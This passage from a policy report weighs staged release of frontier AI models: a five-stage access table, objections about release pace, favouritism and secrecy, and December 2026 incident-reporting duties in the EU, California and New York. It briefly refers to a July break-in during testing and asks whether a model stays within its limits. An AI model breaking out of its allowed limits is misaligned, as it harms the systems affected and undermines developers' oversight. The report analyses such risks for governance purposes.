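| Stage | Users | Question before the next stage | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
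|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own staff and agents | Does it stay within its limits? | Yes, but some harm may already have escaped |
| 2 | Government and independent testers | What could an attacker do with it? | Yes |
| 3 | Approved partners | Have they repaired the flaws it found? | Yes |
| 4 | The public, with safeguards | Do the safeguards hold against real attackers? | Yes, with great disruption |
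| 5 | Anyone who downloads the weights | None | No |

The most practical objection is that a model may be replaced before the evidence on it is complete. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 12 weeks (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and has since released *Claude Fable 5.2*. Early cancer drug approvals in the United States took a median of 3.1 years to convert to regular approval. At Fable's pace, a model that needed as long would have about 13 successors by then. Thirty days of government access alone would take up more than a third of Fable 5's time as the current version.

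Supporters can reply that a regulator need not start again each time. It could approve a range of updates in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans for medical software, and require a full review only when a model crosses a new capability threshold. That would work for small improvements, but less well for abilities nobody planned, such as the virus predictions.

Another objection is that approval before sale comes too late, since the July break-in happened during testing. Requiring the first permit before internal use would address this, but inspectors would need regular access to companies' most closely guarded work, and each permit could slow research that never leads to a product. Requiring permits only for models capable of breaking into other people's systems would limit the burden to a few models.

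Early access is also valuable, so whoever grants it can use it to do favours. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly lets one political party use the newest model before an election and keeps it from the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool. It prefers that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. But favouritism is still possible when companies decide who gets access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* finds that AI developers set their access standards case by case, and some of the organisations that first received Mythos Preview compete with those that did not. Published criteria, a right to apply and an appeal to someone outside the agency or company would help.

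Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. The government has a fair reason to hide the exact questions in its hacking test, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. That does not justify hiding the threshold, the list of covered models or the reasons for a decision. Examiners publish the pass mark for an exam without revealing the questions in advance. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

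The hardest objection is that some rivals do not take part. A source quoted by Axios in August said that the framework depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that." If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, an American company still on its second stage has lost customers without protecting anyone from that model.

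The first Mythos stage was unusual because it gave defenders a head start, and that can still make staging worthwhile. If a rival is six months behind, defenders have six months to repair their software with a tool that attackers do not yet have. The approach of a less careful competitor makes that head start more valuable, but it also limits how long the stages are useful, because once a comparable model is freely available, holding back the original prevents little further misuse. Staging by one country can give defenders time to prepare for such harms, but only an agreement that covers the rivals could do more.

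### Duties to monitor and report in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest legal duties. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can choose to follow, sets deadlines for a first report:

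| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

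The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but the commitment is voluntary. California's law on advanced models, in force since January 2026, is binding. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a stage that most approval proposals do not cover. A New York law with a 72-hour reporting deadline is due to take effect in January 2027.

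A firm reporting deadline makes it easier to punish a company that stays silent, as Cruise did after its 2023 collision. But neither the European nor the Californian law specifies a result that would automatically stop a model's next release, so after each incident officials must still decide what to do while the company continues to expand access.
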